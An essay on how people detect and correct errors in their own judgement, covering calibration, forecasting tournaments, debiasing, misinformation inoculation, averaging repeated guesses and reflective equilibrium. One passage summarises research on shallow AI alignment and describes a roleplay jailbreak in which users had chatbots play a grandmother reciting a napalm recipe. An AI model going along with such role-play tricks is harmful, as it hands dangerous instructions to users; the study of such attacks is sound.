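Few people can accurately recall how their earlier conclusions turned out. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. After the trips, they asked the students to recall those estimates. When students believed an event had happened, most remembered giving it a higher probability than they really had. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think one saw events coming.

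Someone who remembers few surprises has few errors to learn from. Writing judgements down before the results arrive avoids this problem and makes it easier to look for patterns in one's mistakes, as Wei Dai suggested.

### Keeping a record

The procedure has four steps:

1. Before learning the result, write down the claim, how sure one is, the main reasons, and what would show the claim to be false.
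2. When the result arrives, score the judgement.
3. Group the errors by cause, using the written reasons, and check how often the same causes appear among the successes.
4. Adjust later judgements of the same kind, and keep scoring to see whether the adjustment helps.

Suppose a bookseller is 90% sure that each of 20 new titles will sell at least 50 copies by Christmas, but only 13 do. *Calibration* is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right, and hers is poor. If each title really had a 90% chance of selling that many copies, 13 or fewer would do so in only about one in 400 batches of 20.

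The Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in 1950, measures the accuracy of probabilities:

score = average of (probability − result)²

Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability the bookseller gave and the result, which is 1 if the book sells and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. At 90%, each of the 13 successes adds 0.01 to her total and each of the 7 failures adds 0.81, for an average of 0.29. She would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% every time, so her forecasts were worse than admitting she had no idea. If she had said 65% every time, matching the share of books that sold, she would have scored 0.2275.

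Lowering her confidence to 65% improves her calibration but not her discrimination. She still gives every book the same chance of selling, so she can't tell the 7 failures from the 13 successes any better than before. The change is still useful, because she will now turn down a publisher's discount on copies she can't return if the offer is worth taking only for books with at least an 80% chance of selling.

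To improve her discrimination, she has to find out what the failures have in common. Suppose she had read and liked ten of the books, and had ordered the other ten because a publisher's sales rep praised them. Nine of the first ten sold, but only four of the rep's did. If she had given the books she had read a 90% chance of selling and the rep's a 40% chance, her score would have been 0.165.

Statisticians split the Brier score into three parts, which separate the two kinds of improvement:

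score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probabilities she gives and how often books given those probabilities sell. Resolution measures how well she tells books apart, by how far the success rate of the books at each probability lies from the overall success rate of all 20. Variability depends only on that overall rate, so a better forecaster couldn't reduce it for the same books.

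| What she says | Calibration error | Resolution | Variability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every book | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.29 |
| 65% for every book | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
| 90% for books she has read, 40% for the rep's | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.2275 | 0.165 |

But the pattern may be a coincidence. Even if the rep's advice made no difference, a split at least as uneven as nine and four would occur about 6% of the time. If she sorted the books in 20 unrelated ways, such as by length or cover colour, she would have about a 69% chance of finding at least one split that uneven. The optimizer's curse applies to the search for the best explanation of one's errors, as it does to any other search. She should treat the pattern as a guess and test it on the next batch of books.

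### Forecasting tournaments

Political forecasts provide some of the best evidence on whether people can improve, because they produce many clear results. From 2011, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a tournament in which five university groups competed to predict world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the Good Judgment Project, the group that produced the best forecasts in both years. Its members estimated the probabilities of 199 outcomes, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

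The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to get training or no training, and to work alone or in online teams. The training took about 45 minutes. The more effective version taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates and to beware of overconfidence. In the second year, the researchers put the 60 best forecasters from the first year, whom they called superforecasters, into teams of their own.

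The table gives average scores for the second year. The tournament used Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, so a yes-or-no forecast scores twice what it would on the scale in the bookseller's example. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5 on the tournament's scale.

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
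| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In each of the project's four years, trained forecasters who worked alone scored 6 to 12% better than untrained ones. That is a large gain for less than an hour of training, though working in teams helped more. Training and teamwork both improved resolution as well as calibration, so forecasters did more than lower their confidence.

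The superforecasters' scores didn't fall back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if their first-year lead had been luck. But they now had excellent colleagues, and they made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary team members. Their lead therefore came from some mixture of skill, good colleagues and effort.

These results don't show how much people learn from their own errors. Everyone in the project received Brier scores, so there was no group without feedback for comparison. People who had taken part in earlier years were not clearly more accurate than newcomers, which suggests that receiving scores isn't enough to improve accuracy. Forecasters who kept returning to the same question did better, but that may be because they were more diligent.

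In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of the principles they had learned they used in a forecast. Those who compared the event with similar past events were the most accurate. Those who cited a post-mortem, an examination of what had gone wrong earlier, did worse than others. People tend to hold post-mortems after a bad forecast, so this doesn't necessarily mean that post-mortems are harmful.

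The forecasts from the first two years also contained a pattern that a careful record can reveal. When people said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 70% of the time early in the life of a question, compared with about 90% near the end. Mellers and colleagues attributed this to a failure to update. A forecaster who noticed the pattern could lower their early certainties sharply and their late ones only slightly, which is better than lowering all of them by the same amount.

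A single bad result is much harder to learn from. One question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such an event happened in a four-month period, and lowered the figure as time passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44, worse than the 1.31 averaged by untrained people working alone. Anyone who stopped using past frequencies because of this would have become a worse forecaster. Events that a forecaster gives a 20% chance should happen one time in five, and only a long record can show whether they happen more often.

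### Training people to avoid particular errors

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested ways to reduce specific biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. In two experiments, each covering three biases, people either watched a 30-minute video or played a computer game for about an hour. Both the video and the game explained the biases and suggested ways to counter them. Players also made judgements as amateur detectives, then received feedback on how biased those judgements had been.

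| Training | Fall in bias straight afterwards | Fall in bias two or three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% |
| Video, second experiment | 26% | 19% |

The first game taught players about three forms of confirmation bias, but they improved just as much on three others that it didn't cover. Two months later, they were still 0.65 standard deviations better than before playing on the untaught forms, and 0.24 better on the taught ones.

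People who watched the video were better at recognising and naming the biases straight afterwards, but those who played the game were less biased. So knowing about a bias evidently isn't enough to avoid it, and people who admit to being biased are no better at avoiding errors either. The game's personal feedback may explain why it worked better, but the game also took twice as long as the video. The experiments had no untrained group, so part of the improvement could have come from practice at taking the tests.

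These were still tests of bias, and people might behave differently when nobody is testing them. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, gave the first game to business students in Paris and looked at how they handled an exercise in one of their ordinary courses. Nobody told the students that the game and the exercise were connected.

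Each student ran an imaginary racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day or withdraw at considerable cost. The exercise was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. One graph showed the temperatures at which the team's engines had failed, with no obvious pattern. Students who compared it with a graph of the races without failures could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in such cold. The bookseller would make a similar mistake if she looked for causes only among the books that didn't sell.

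Among students who hadn't yet played the game, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of those who had. Of the students who had played 11 days before, 57% chose to race, and of those who had played six or seven weeks before, 63% did, a difference that could be due to chance. So the benefit seems to have lasted and carried over to a very different problem, though most students who had played the game still got it wrong.

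Students chose when to take the training, so the study wasn't a randomised experiment, and more careful students may have signed up earlier. To check for this, Sellier and colleagues compared students who had played within three days before the exercise with those who played within three days after it, and the gap was larger, at 48% against 73%. Still, this is one study with one exercise, in which the cautious choice was the right one. The game also made students less confident in their decisions, so they may have become more cautious rather than better judges. Testing this would require a second exercise in which racing is the right choice. Trained students did give fewer written arguments that supported racing, which is some evidence that they judged better.

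### Learning from other people's errors

Rare mistakes seldom turn up in one person's record. If a blind spot affects one judgement in a hundred, a record of 20 judgements has only an 18% chance of including an example. Fifty people who each keep such a record will probably have about ten examples between them.

People may also learn more easily from other people's mistakes than from their own. In *Not Learning From Failure* (2019), the psychologists Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach gave people questions with two possible answers and told them whether they had chosen correctly. With only two options, either reply revealed the right answer. Yet people who were told they were right did better on a later test than people who were told they were wrong. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach think people stop paying attention when they fail because failure hurts their pride. When people watched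 others answer, they learned as much from failures as from successes.

Psychological inoculation tries to show people how persuaders have misled others before the same thing happens to them. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire studied beliefs so widely shared that people had hardly ever heard anyone attack them, such as the belief that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. When students had read only arguments for such a belief, a strong attack easily weakened it. Students who had first read weak attacks and replies to them resisted better. McGuire compared this to vaccinating people with a weakened virus.

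This kind of inoculation can protect false beliefs as well as true ones. One belief McGuire used was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to check for tuberculosis, a practice health authorities later stopped recommending. Researchers now often teach people to recognise manipulation techniques instead of defending particular beliefs. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five videos of about 90 seconds each. Each video warned viewers about one technique, such as emotional language or a false choice between two options, using harmless, funny examples.

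In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, viewers then rated invented social media posts, some of which used the technique. In the first five, the videos improved people's ability to recognise the technique by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. They had less effect on whether people could tell which posts to trust (0.10 to 0.32) and on the quality of what people were willing to share (0.10 to 0.22). The researchers also ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements and, within a day, asked some viewers to identify the technique in a headline. Viewers were right more often than people who had not seen a video, but by less than 5 percentage points. This was just short of the smallest effect that Roozenbeek and colleagues had decided in advance would be worthwhile.

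Recognising a technique when a researcher asks about it is easier than noticing it while scrolling. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), people watched the video on emotional language partway through an imitation feed, in which they could like and share posts. The video slightly reduced the sharing of emotionally manipulative posts when the feed held only posts invented to test that technique. It had no clear effect on sharing when the researchers added invented posts that used other techniques, or when they replaced the invented posts with real tweets. The real tweets were emotional but not necessarily manipulative, so people may have had good reason to share some of them.

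### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Inoculation also comes as a game. In *Bad News*, which more than a million people have played, players spread misinformation to gain followers and learn six common techniques for doing so. Early studies found that players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, objected that players might have become more suspicious of everything.

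Suppose someone believes 80% of true stories and 40% of false ones. In the bell-curve model, if they raise their threshold for belief until they believe only 26% of false stories, they will also believe only 67% of true ones. This would look like a success in a study that measured only belief in false stories. But if 90 of every 100 stories they read are true, the number they judge correctly will fall from 78 to 68.

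Modirrousta-Galian and Higham separated the two effects by treating each point on the rating scale as a possible threshold and working out what share of true and false headlines people would accept at each one. If a game makes people better at telling true from false, they will accept more true headlines for any given share of false headlines accepted. The reanalysis covered five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. Where the true and false headlines were comparable, players had mostly become more willing to call any headline false, and were no better at telling the two apart.

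In one study that seemed to be an exception, about 1,000 people in India got better at telling true headlines from false ones after playing *Bad News*, by 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone had rated one set of headlines before the game and another after it, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the test with 150 Indian participants in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, swapping the two sets for half of them. They found no clear improvement.

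Supporters of inoculation have replied with larger collections of evidence. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* combined 42 studies and found that inoculation made false information less believable, by 0.36 standard deviations, and true information more believable, by 0.20. General suspicion couldn't produce that result, because it would lower belief in both. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) then reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people, using methods that separate discrimination from suspicion, as the critics had asked. It found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, quotes its conclusion that inoculation didn't make people more suspicious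 in general, and calls it a direct rebuttal of the critics' earlier analysis.

Most single experiments could fail to detect a small but real benefit. Seabrooke and colleagues list results for *Bad News* in which nearly all the estimated changes in discrimination are slightly positive, and none outside the Indian study is above 0.2 standard deviations. So inoculation probably does help a little on average. But it may sometimes make people more suspicious too, because suspicion rose by more than discrimination did in many of the same experiments. When four research teams repeated an early *Bad News* experiment with more true posts, the game reduced belief in true posts about as much as in false ones. Two of the researchers behind the 2026 analysis also helped to develop the videos, while the critics have been defending their own earlier result.

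Feedback may help here too. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added feedback exercises to such games. In one experiment with 2,558 people, those who played *Bad News* and did the exercises became slightly better at telling true from false, by 0.06 standard deviations, while those who only played the game did not improve.

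### When results are missing or misleading

A person's own record can also make them more suspicious, because it usually leaves out the ideas they rejected. The bookseller finds out which of the books she ordered failed, but not which of the books she refused would have sold. She sees only the mistakes she made by saying yes, so she may start refusing more books. She could correct for this by checking how some of the rejected books sold elsewhere. Bessemer Venture Partners, an American investment firm, publishes a list of successful companies it declined to invest in, including Apple and Google.

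Some judgements can't be checked against results. If a woman decides that it would be wrong to move her father into a care home, nothing that happens later will show whether she was right. She can record the predictions behind her decision, such as how lonely he would be there and how tired she will be if he stays. If she often overestimates how lonely her relatives will be, she can correct for that. But she can't learn from these results how much weight to give his loneliness against her exhaustion. Later regret would be some evidence that she decided wrongly, though people also come to approve of what they have already done.

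Morewedge and colleagues note that whether people can become experts in a field seems to depend on factors such as how clear the feedback is and how often the outcome occurs. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, and their probabilities for rain are well calibrated. Ethics has no comparable feedback, and philosophers trained in logic reverse their preferences between similar moral dilemmas just as other academics do.

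People whose decisions give them few results to learn from can practise on questions with known answers. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, worked with developers on a calibration game for its staff, according to *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*. But calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Weather forecasters are overconfident on general knowledge questions, so someone who becomes well calibrated about river lengths may still be overconfident about people. A better exercise is to break a rare decision into smaller predictions about it. A couple who will buy only two houses in their lives can still make 20 predictions about each, such as the heating bill, the journey to work and how often they will use the garden.

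Even when a result arrives, the person who made the judgement often decides what it means. Suppose the bookseller excuses four of her seven failures. She says that one book, which sold 46 copies, came close enough, and that the other three came out during a heatwave that kept customers away. She now counts 17 successes out of 20, or 85%, and concludes that she was right to be 90% sure. Some of the excuses may be fair. But if she leaves out failures caused by bad weather, she should also leave out any successes caused by good weather, and she is unlikely to look for those. She can guard against this by deciding beforehand how many copies a book must sell, and by what date, to count as a success, and by asking an assistant to do the counting.

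An examiner who confuses length with quality won't discover the mistake by rereading the essays, or by asking an assistant or colleague who makes the same one. She needs a result that doesn't depend on anyone's taste in essays, such as how well the students later do in a subject with right and wrong answers, though that measures something slightly different from essay quality.

Persuaders can also make an accurate record out of date. The sales rep may notice that the bookseller has stopped ordering the books he praises, and start sending advance copies to a customer whose taste she trusts. The bookseller then hears about the books from the customer, reads them in a good mood and records them as her own choices, which used to sell 90% of the time. Similarly, people who learned to recognise fraudulent emails by their bad spelling lose that protection once fraudsters start spelling correctly.

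Continuing to score her choices helps her notice the change. If each still had a 90% chance of selling, there would be less than a 1% chance that three or more of the next five would fail, so three failures should make her re-examine where she gets her ideas. By then she has already paid for the books. Someone who has bought a house or joined a cult on a persuader's advice may not get a second chance to use what they have learned.

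## Resolving conflicts between one's own judgements

People can find some of their mistakes before they see any results. Suppose a woman feels that a builder's quote is fair, but when she adds up the materials and labour, they come to half of what he is asking. She knows before paying him that either her feeling or her sum must be wrong.

### Checking intuition against reasoning

In a 2018 discussion with Wei Dai, Rohin Shah suggested that explicit reasoning should help people detect adversarial inputs. Shah expected people's quick judgements about values to be horribly wrong in unfamiliar situations, but was less sure that careful reasoning would fail there too. Dai agreed that people have a safety mechanism of this kind, because they feel confused when their intuition and reasoning conflict.

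The confusion is informative because an idea that exploits a flaw in one way of judging may not fool another. A salesman's charm can make a car feel like a bargain to a customer, but it won't change the total when she adds up the repayments. When the lenient judge described earlier accepted an idea, it had a 47% chance of being good. If the judge also uses a second way of judging that is just as accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, the chance rises to 88% when the idea passes the second test and drops to 16% when it fails. If both ways of judging always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 47%.

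Dai pointed out that intuition and reasoning can be wrong in the same direction, as they are in motivated reasoning. The man who fell in love with the cottage felt good about it and then reasoned his way to the same conclusion. Someone can also trust one kind of judgement so much that they overrule the other. And people who are confused about their values may not know which choice is safe. Dai thought the mechanism might often be enough to stop human persuaders, but doubted it would withstand a much more powerful search for persuasive ideas.

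People seem to sense when their own judgements conflict, even if they don't mention it. In 2008 the psychologists Wim De Neys and Tamara Glumicic gave people problems like this one. A group contains 995 lawyers and 5 engineers. Someone picked at random from it is introverted and writes computer programs for fun. Is he a lawyer or an engineer? The description suggests an engineer, but lawyer is the better answer unless the description is more than 199 times as common among engineers as among lawyers. People who were thinking aloud rarely mentioned the sizes of the two groups. Yet people took longer over such problems than over ones where the description and the numbers agreed, reread the numbers more often, and remembered them better in a surprise test. Most still gave the answer that fitted the description, so sensing the conflict wasn't enough to resolve it.

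People don't always need to reason to avoid the mistake. In later experiments, Bence Bago and De Neys had people answer similar problems under time pressure, then again after thinking. People whose final answer was right had usually given it the first time.

Thinking a conflict through may still make people harder to manipulate. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) compares people with language models, which companies train to be both helpful and harmless. Users can get dangerous instructions out of a model by setting these aims against each other. For example, some asked chatbots to play a dead grandmother who used to recite the recipe for napalm at bedtime. Fraudsters create similar conflicts for people. One might phone an employee, pretend to be a colleague who can't open an important file just before a deadline, and ask for a password. The employee wants to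 help and to follow the security rules, but can't do both.

Millière argues that people resist such tricks better because they can stop and ask what would happen if they refused, or whether there is a safer way to help. They often fail to do this when they are rushed, stressed or overloaded, so a fraudster has reason to invent a deadline. Millière draws on earlier work in psychology but does not test whether employees who stop to think give away fewer passwords. Thinking can also make things worse if people consider only one side. Thinking hard while preparing made the debaters more confident in whichever side they had drawn.

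### How much a second judgement adds

When the judgements are numbers, one can calculate how much shared errors reduce the benefit of combining them. Suppose someone makes n estimates of the same quantity. Each has an error with variance s², and r is the correlation between the errors of any two estimates. The variance of the sum of the errors is n × s², plus r × s² for each of the n × (n − 1) ordered pairs. Averaging divides the sum by n, which divides its variance by n², so:

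variance of the average = s² × [1 + (n − 1) × r] / n

The table shows how much of the original error variance remains.

| Estimates averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 84% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 82% |
| No limit | 0% | 50% | 80% |

Averaging two estimates of the same quantity halves the variance if their errors are unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging two estimates removes only a tenth of the variance, and averaging any number of them removes no more than a fifth. Looking at a question in one new way is therefore often better than going over it ten times in the same way.

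One person's guesses tend to share much of their error. In three annual competitions, visitors to Dutch casinos guessed how many objects were in a giant champagne glass, and many guessed more than once. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed nearly 1.2 million of these guesses in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*. The correlation between a person's first two guesses was above 0.8 when they made both at once, and about 0.5 when they made them several weeks apart. Averaging two guesses made at once reduced the squared error by 16 to 18%, and averaging two made more than five weeks apart reduced it by about 30%. (These reductions are larger than the 10% and 25% calculated from the correlations because they are averages of each person's percentage gain.) People chose when to guess, so those who waited may also have differed in other ways.

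Part of each person's error was a personal tendency to guess too high or too low. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that the variance of this tendency across people was about twice the variance of the random noise in one person's guesses. Averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person would therefore leave about two thirds of the variance of a single guess, whereas averaging one guess each from two strangers would leave half. Neither method removes an error that everyone tends to make. In 2015 the average guess was 86% too high, even by a measure that limits the influence of very large guesses.

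Averaging is also a poor response to an adversarial input. Suppose a customer's gut feeling and her calculations usually give a car about the same score out of 20, but a charming salesman raises her gut score by 10. If she averages the two scores, she will still overrate the car by 5. She would do better to notice that her scores have never been this far apart and find out why.

### Guessing twice

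In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with 611 students.

| Experiment | Squared error of the first guess | Squared error of the average | Reduction |
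|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediately | 555 | 508 | 8% |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks later | 542 | 447 | 18% |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediately | 589 | 541 | 8% |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks later | 517 | 467 | 10% |

In both experiments the second guesses were worse than the first on average, so people hadn't simply looked up the answers. A worse guess can still help if it is wrong in the other direction. If the right answer is 30% and the first guess is 40%, any second guess above 0% and below 40% will make the average of the two more accurate than the first guess. The benefit of waiting is less certain, because in the repeat the gain over the first guess was about the same in points after three weeks as immediately.

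### Considering the opposite

A person may not have to wait if they can deliberately think about the question differently. In the 1979 experiment on the death penalty, people found fault with whichever study contradicted their view. In *Considering the opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston tried to prevent this by telling some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The second instruction reduced the bias more, and it also worked better in another experiment, in which people tested their impressions of someone's personality. This may be because biased people already feel fair, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing new to do.

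Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, combined this technique with averaging and called the result dialectical bootstrapping. They asked 101 students to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Half of the students then simply guessed again. The other half followed four steps:

1. Assume that the first estimate is wrong.
2. Think of a few reasons why, including assumptions that could be mistaken.
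3. Work out what these reasons imply, and whether the estimate was too high or too low.
4. Make a second estimate from this new perspective.

Averaging the two guesses reduced the typical error by 4.1% for students who followed the steps for a dialectical guess and by 0.3% for those who just guessed again. Averaging a student's first guess with another student's would have reduced it by 7.1%, so Herzog and Hertwig concluded that a dialectical guess is worth about half as much as someone else's opinion.

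White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the same data and found no advantage for the four steps. Herzog and Hertwig had used each student's median improvement across the 40 events. Students who just guessed again had repeated their first answer 20% of the time, and for most of them the median improvement was exactly zero. When White and Antonakis instead compared each student's typical error before and after averaging, both groups had improved by 5.1 years. Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, accepted that the result depends on the measure. But they saw nothing wrong with a measure that reflects people's reluctance to change their answers, since the steps are meant to overcome that reluctance.

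The third step may even do harm. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) reports nine studies with 8,465 people, in which some participants had to say whether their first guess was too high or too low before they guessed again. These participants more often made a second guess that was more extreme than their first. That helped when the right answer was extreme. For example, only 16% of people in one study preferred Indian food to Mexican food, so someone who had guessed 30% would do better by moving to 20%. But most answers were nearer the middle, and on those questions the extra step reduced the benefit of averaging the two guesses and sometimes reversed it.

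Gaertig and Simmons suggest an explanation. People who just guess again may be drawing from the same range of possibilities, and if that range is centred on the truth, the second guess will usually correct the first. In their illustration, the average of the two guesses is then closer to the truth than the first guess 64% of the time. People who consciously choose a direction may have no idea which one is right, since their first guess was already the best they could do. If they choose at random and adjust from their first guess, the average is closer to the truth only 44% of the time.

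Another approach is to make the second guess from the point of view of someone one often disagrees with. *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates* reported that this worked in five experiments with 6,425 adults, but a reanalysis found no improvement. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* then described three further experiments, with 2,884 people, in which the method made estimates more accurate on hard questions and less accurate on easier ones. This makes sense, because someone with a good first guess has more to lose by moving away from it. But people often can't tell whether a question is easy for them or only seems easy.

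The simplest method, guessing again and averaging, therefore has the best support, though its benefit is small. Considering the opposite instead helps people judge evidence for a view they already hold, without needing numbers.

### Reflective equilibrium

People can't average two moral judgements if one is that an act is right and the other that it is wrong. Many philosophers instead use a procedure that Nelson Goodman described in 1955 for the rules of logic. John Rawls later applied it to justice and named it *reflective equilibrium*. In outline, it works as follows:

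1. Collect judgements about particular cases that one made calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain.
2. Look for general principles that would explain them.
3. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, revise whichever seems less credible after thinking about both.
4. Compare the result with rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant facts about the world.
5. Repeat until everything fits together.

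A woman deciding whether to move her father into a care home may have promised him she never would, and may believe that people must always keep their promises. But when a friend broke the same promise after his mother's third bad fall, she thought he was right. So she has to change her mind about either her friend or promises. If she is surer about her friend, she might decide that such a promise is no longer binding once keeping it becomes dangerous. She then has to apply this to her own promise, which she should still keep if her father is lonely but safe.

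The procedure finds inconsistencies, but a consistent set of beliefs can still be false. In 1980 Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out that many people accept the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a run of losses makes a win more likely. They accept it both as a general rule and when judging particular bets, so their beliefs are consistent but false. The slave-owning planter could likewise find principles that match his outrage.

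Nobody can check whether reflective equilibrium leads to moral truth, because there is no list of right answers, but psychologists have studied some of its steps. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman showed professional philosophers pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders, then asked whether they accepted related general principles. The order affected which principles they endorsed. If someone's principles depend on which case they considered first, their equilibrium may depend on it too.

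People can also make their judgements agree by distorting them. Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon had people decide an invented libel case about a message posted on the internet. One issue was whether the internet was more like a newspaper or a telephone system. After people had reached a verdict, their opinions on this and other issues had shifted to support it, which made their beliefs more coherent, although they had learned nothing new about those issues. Someone using reflective equilibrium can guard against this by writing down how sure they are of each judgement before they start, and by working through the cases again in a different order to see whether they reach the same conclusions.

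### Internal Double Crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian nonprofit that has run workshops on reasoning, teaches a less formal exercise called Internal Double Crux. It adapts a technique for two people who disagree. They look for a *crux*, a claim that matters so much to someone's position that they would change their mind about the main question if they changed their mind about the claim. In the internal version, one person takes both sides:

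1. Choose a question on which one feels torn, and give each side a name that it could accept.
2. Write down one thing that matters to the side that feels more urgent.
3. Switch sides and write down what seems true in that point before answering it.
4. Keep switching, and look for a claim on which the disagreement depends.
5. Check whether both sides can accept the conclusion, and plan what to do next.

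The man with the cottage could try this before he makes an offer, instead of collecting more stories about contented commuters. On one side he might write that he wants to wake up somewhere quiet. On the other, he might admit that his flat is noisy, but write that three hours on a train would leave him too tired to enjoy the quiet. After a few rounds he may realise that he would be just as happy with a quiet flat near his office.

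No published controlled trial has tested Internal Double Crux. The closest evidence comes from a similar exercise in psychotherapy, in which a client moves between two chairs and speaks for a different side of the conflict in each. In 1986 Kathleen Clarke and Leslie Greenberg compared this exercise with training in problem solving for people who were struggling with a decision, and found that the exercise reduced indecision more. But someone can feel less torn and still decide badly. A person who is good at arguing for one side may talk down the other, even when the other is an uneasy feeling that is hard to put into words but may be right.

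### Evidence that one's own reasoning is impaired

It is harder to resolve a conflict between a conclusion and evidence that one's reasoning is currently impaired. Evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is, rather than about the question itself, is called *higher-order evidence*. The philosopher David Christensen gives the example of a junior doctor who confidently diagnoses a patient and then learns from a nurse that he himself has been awake for 36 hours. The nurse's remark contains no information about the patient, but the doctor seems right to become less sure of his diagnosis until he has checked it.

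Adam Elga devised another standard example, in which a pilot flying alone correctly works out that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airport. She then notices that the air in her cabin is thin enough to cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's judgement while often leaving them feeling fine. Suppose that when pilots in this state conclude that they have enough fuel, they are wrong 40% of the time.

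Some philosophers think the pilot should stay confident, because the figures on her instruments still imply that she has enough fuel, whatever the air is like. Christensen thinks she should become less sure, even though this means giving good evidence less weight than it deserves. She has to judge how far to trust her sum without relying on the sum itself. Otherwise she could argue that she has enough fuel, that she concluded this, and that her mind must therefore be working well, but a pilot who had made a mistake could argue the same way. The argument resembles the dogmatist's reason for ignoring an announcement about her flight.

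Among 100 pilots in this position, all feel sure that they have enough fuel, but only 60 do. If they all fly on, 40 will run out, whereas landing at a nearer airfield would mean an unnecessary stop for 60. They should clearly land, but philosophers disagree about what the 60 should believe. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that a pilot who ignores the warning might still know that she has enough fuel. Her fault would be that she manages her beliefs in a way that would also lead her to keep false ones.

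Higher-order evidence is useful only to people who recognise it. In August 2005 a Helios Airways plane climbed out of Cyprus without pressurising properly. A horn sounded, but the crew mistook it for another warning that used the same sound. They soon lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died when the plane ran out of fuel and crashed near Athens.

### Believing that one is reliably wrong

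Someone who is usually wrong when relying on a single ability can do well by believing the opposite of what it suggests. If a man's sense of direction is wrong 80% of the time when he chooses between left and right, he can turn left whenever he feels he should turn right, and right whenever he feels he should turn left. He will then go the correct way 80% of the time.

Andy Egan and Elga argue in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (2005) that people can't do this with their final judgements. Suppose that after allowing for everything he knows, including his bad sense of direction, the man is 90% sure that the station is on the left. If he also believes that such final judgements are right only 20% of the time, he should be only 20% sure that it is on the left. But then he is 80% sure that it is on the right, which is now his final judgement, and he has the same reason to reject it, so no firm answer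 is stable. Egan and Elga conclude that he should give up his firm opinion, and once he does, he is no longer reliably wrong.

People can still admit that they make mistakes. An author can believe every sentence in her book while expecting it to contain a few errors, because each sentence on its own is probably true. She would be inconsistent only if she thought most of the sentences she believed were false.

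### Can a faulty judge correct itself?

Anyone who checks their judgement has to use that same judgement, and some of these checks are worthless. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagines a driver who has never tested her fuel gauge. Each time she looks at it, she believes the reading and so records that the gauge was right. After a hundred readings the gauge has a perfect record, but she has learned nothing about its accuracy, because she would have recorded a success whatever was in the tank.

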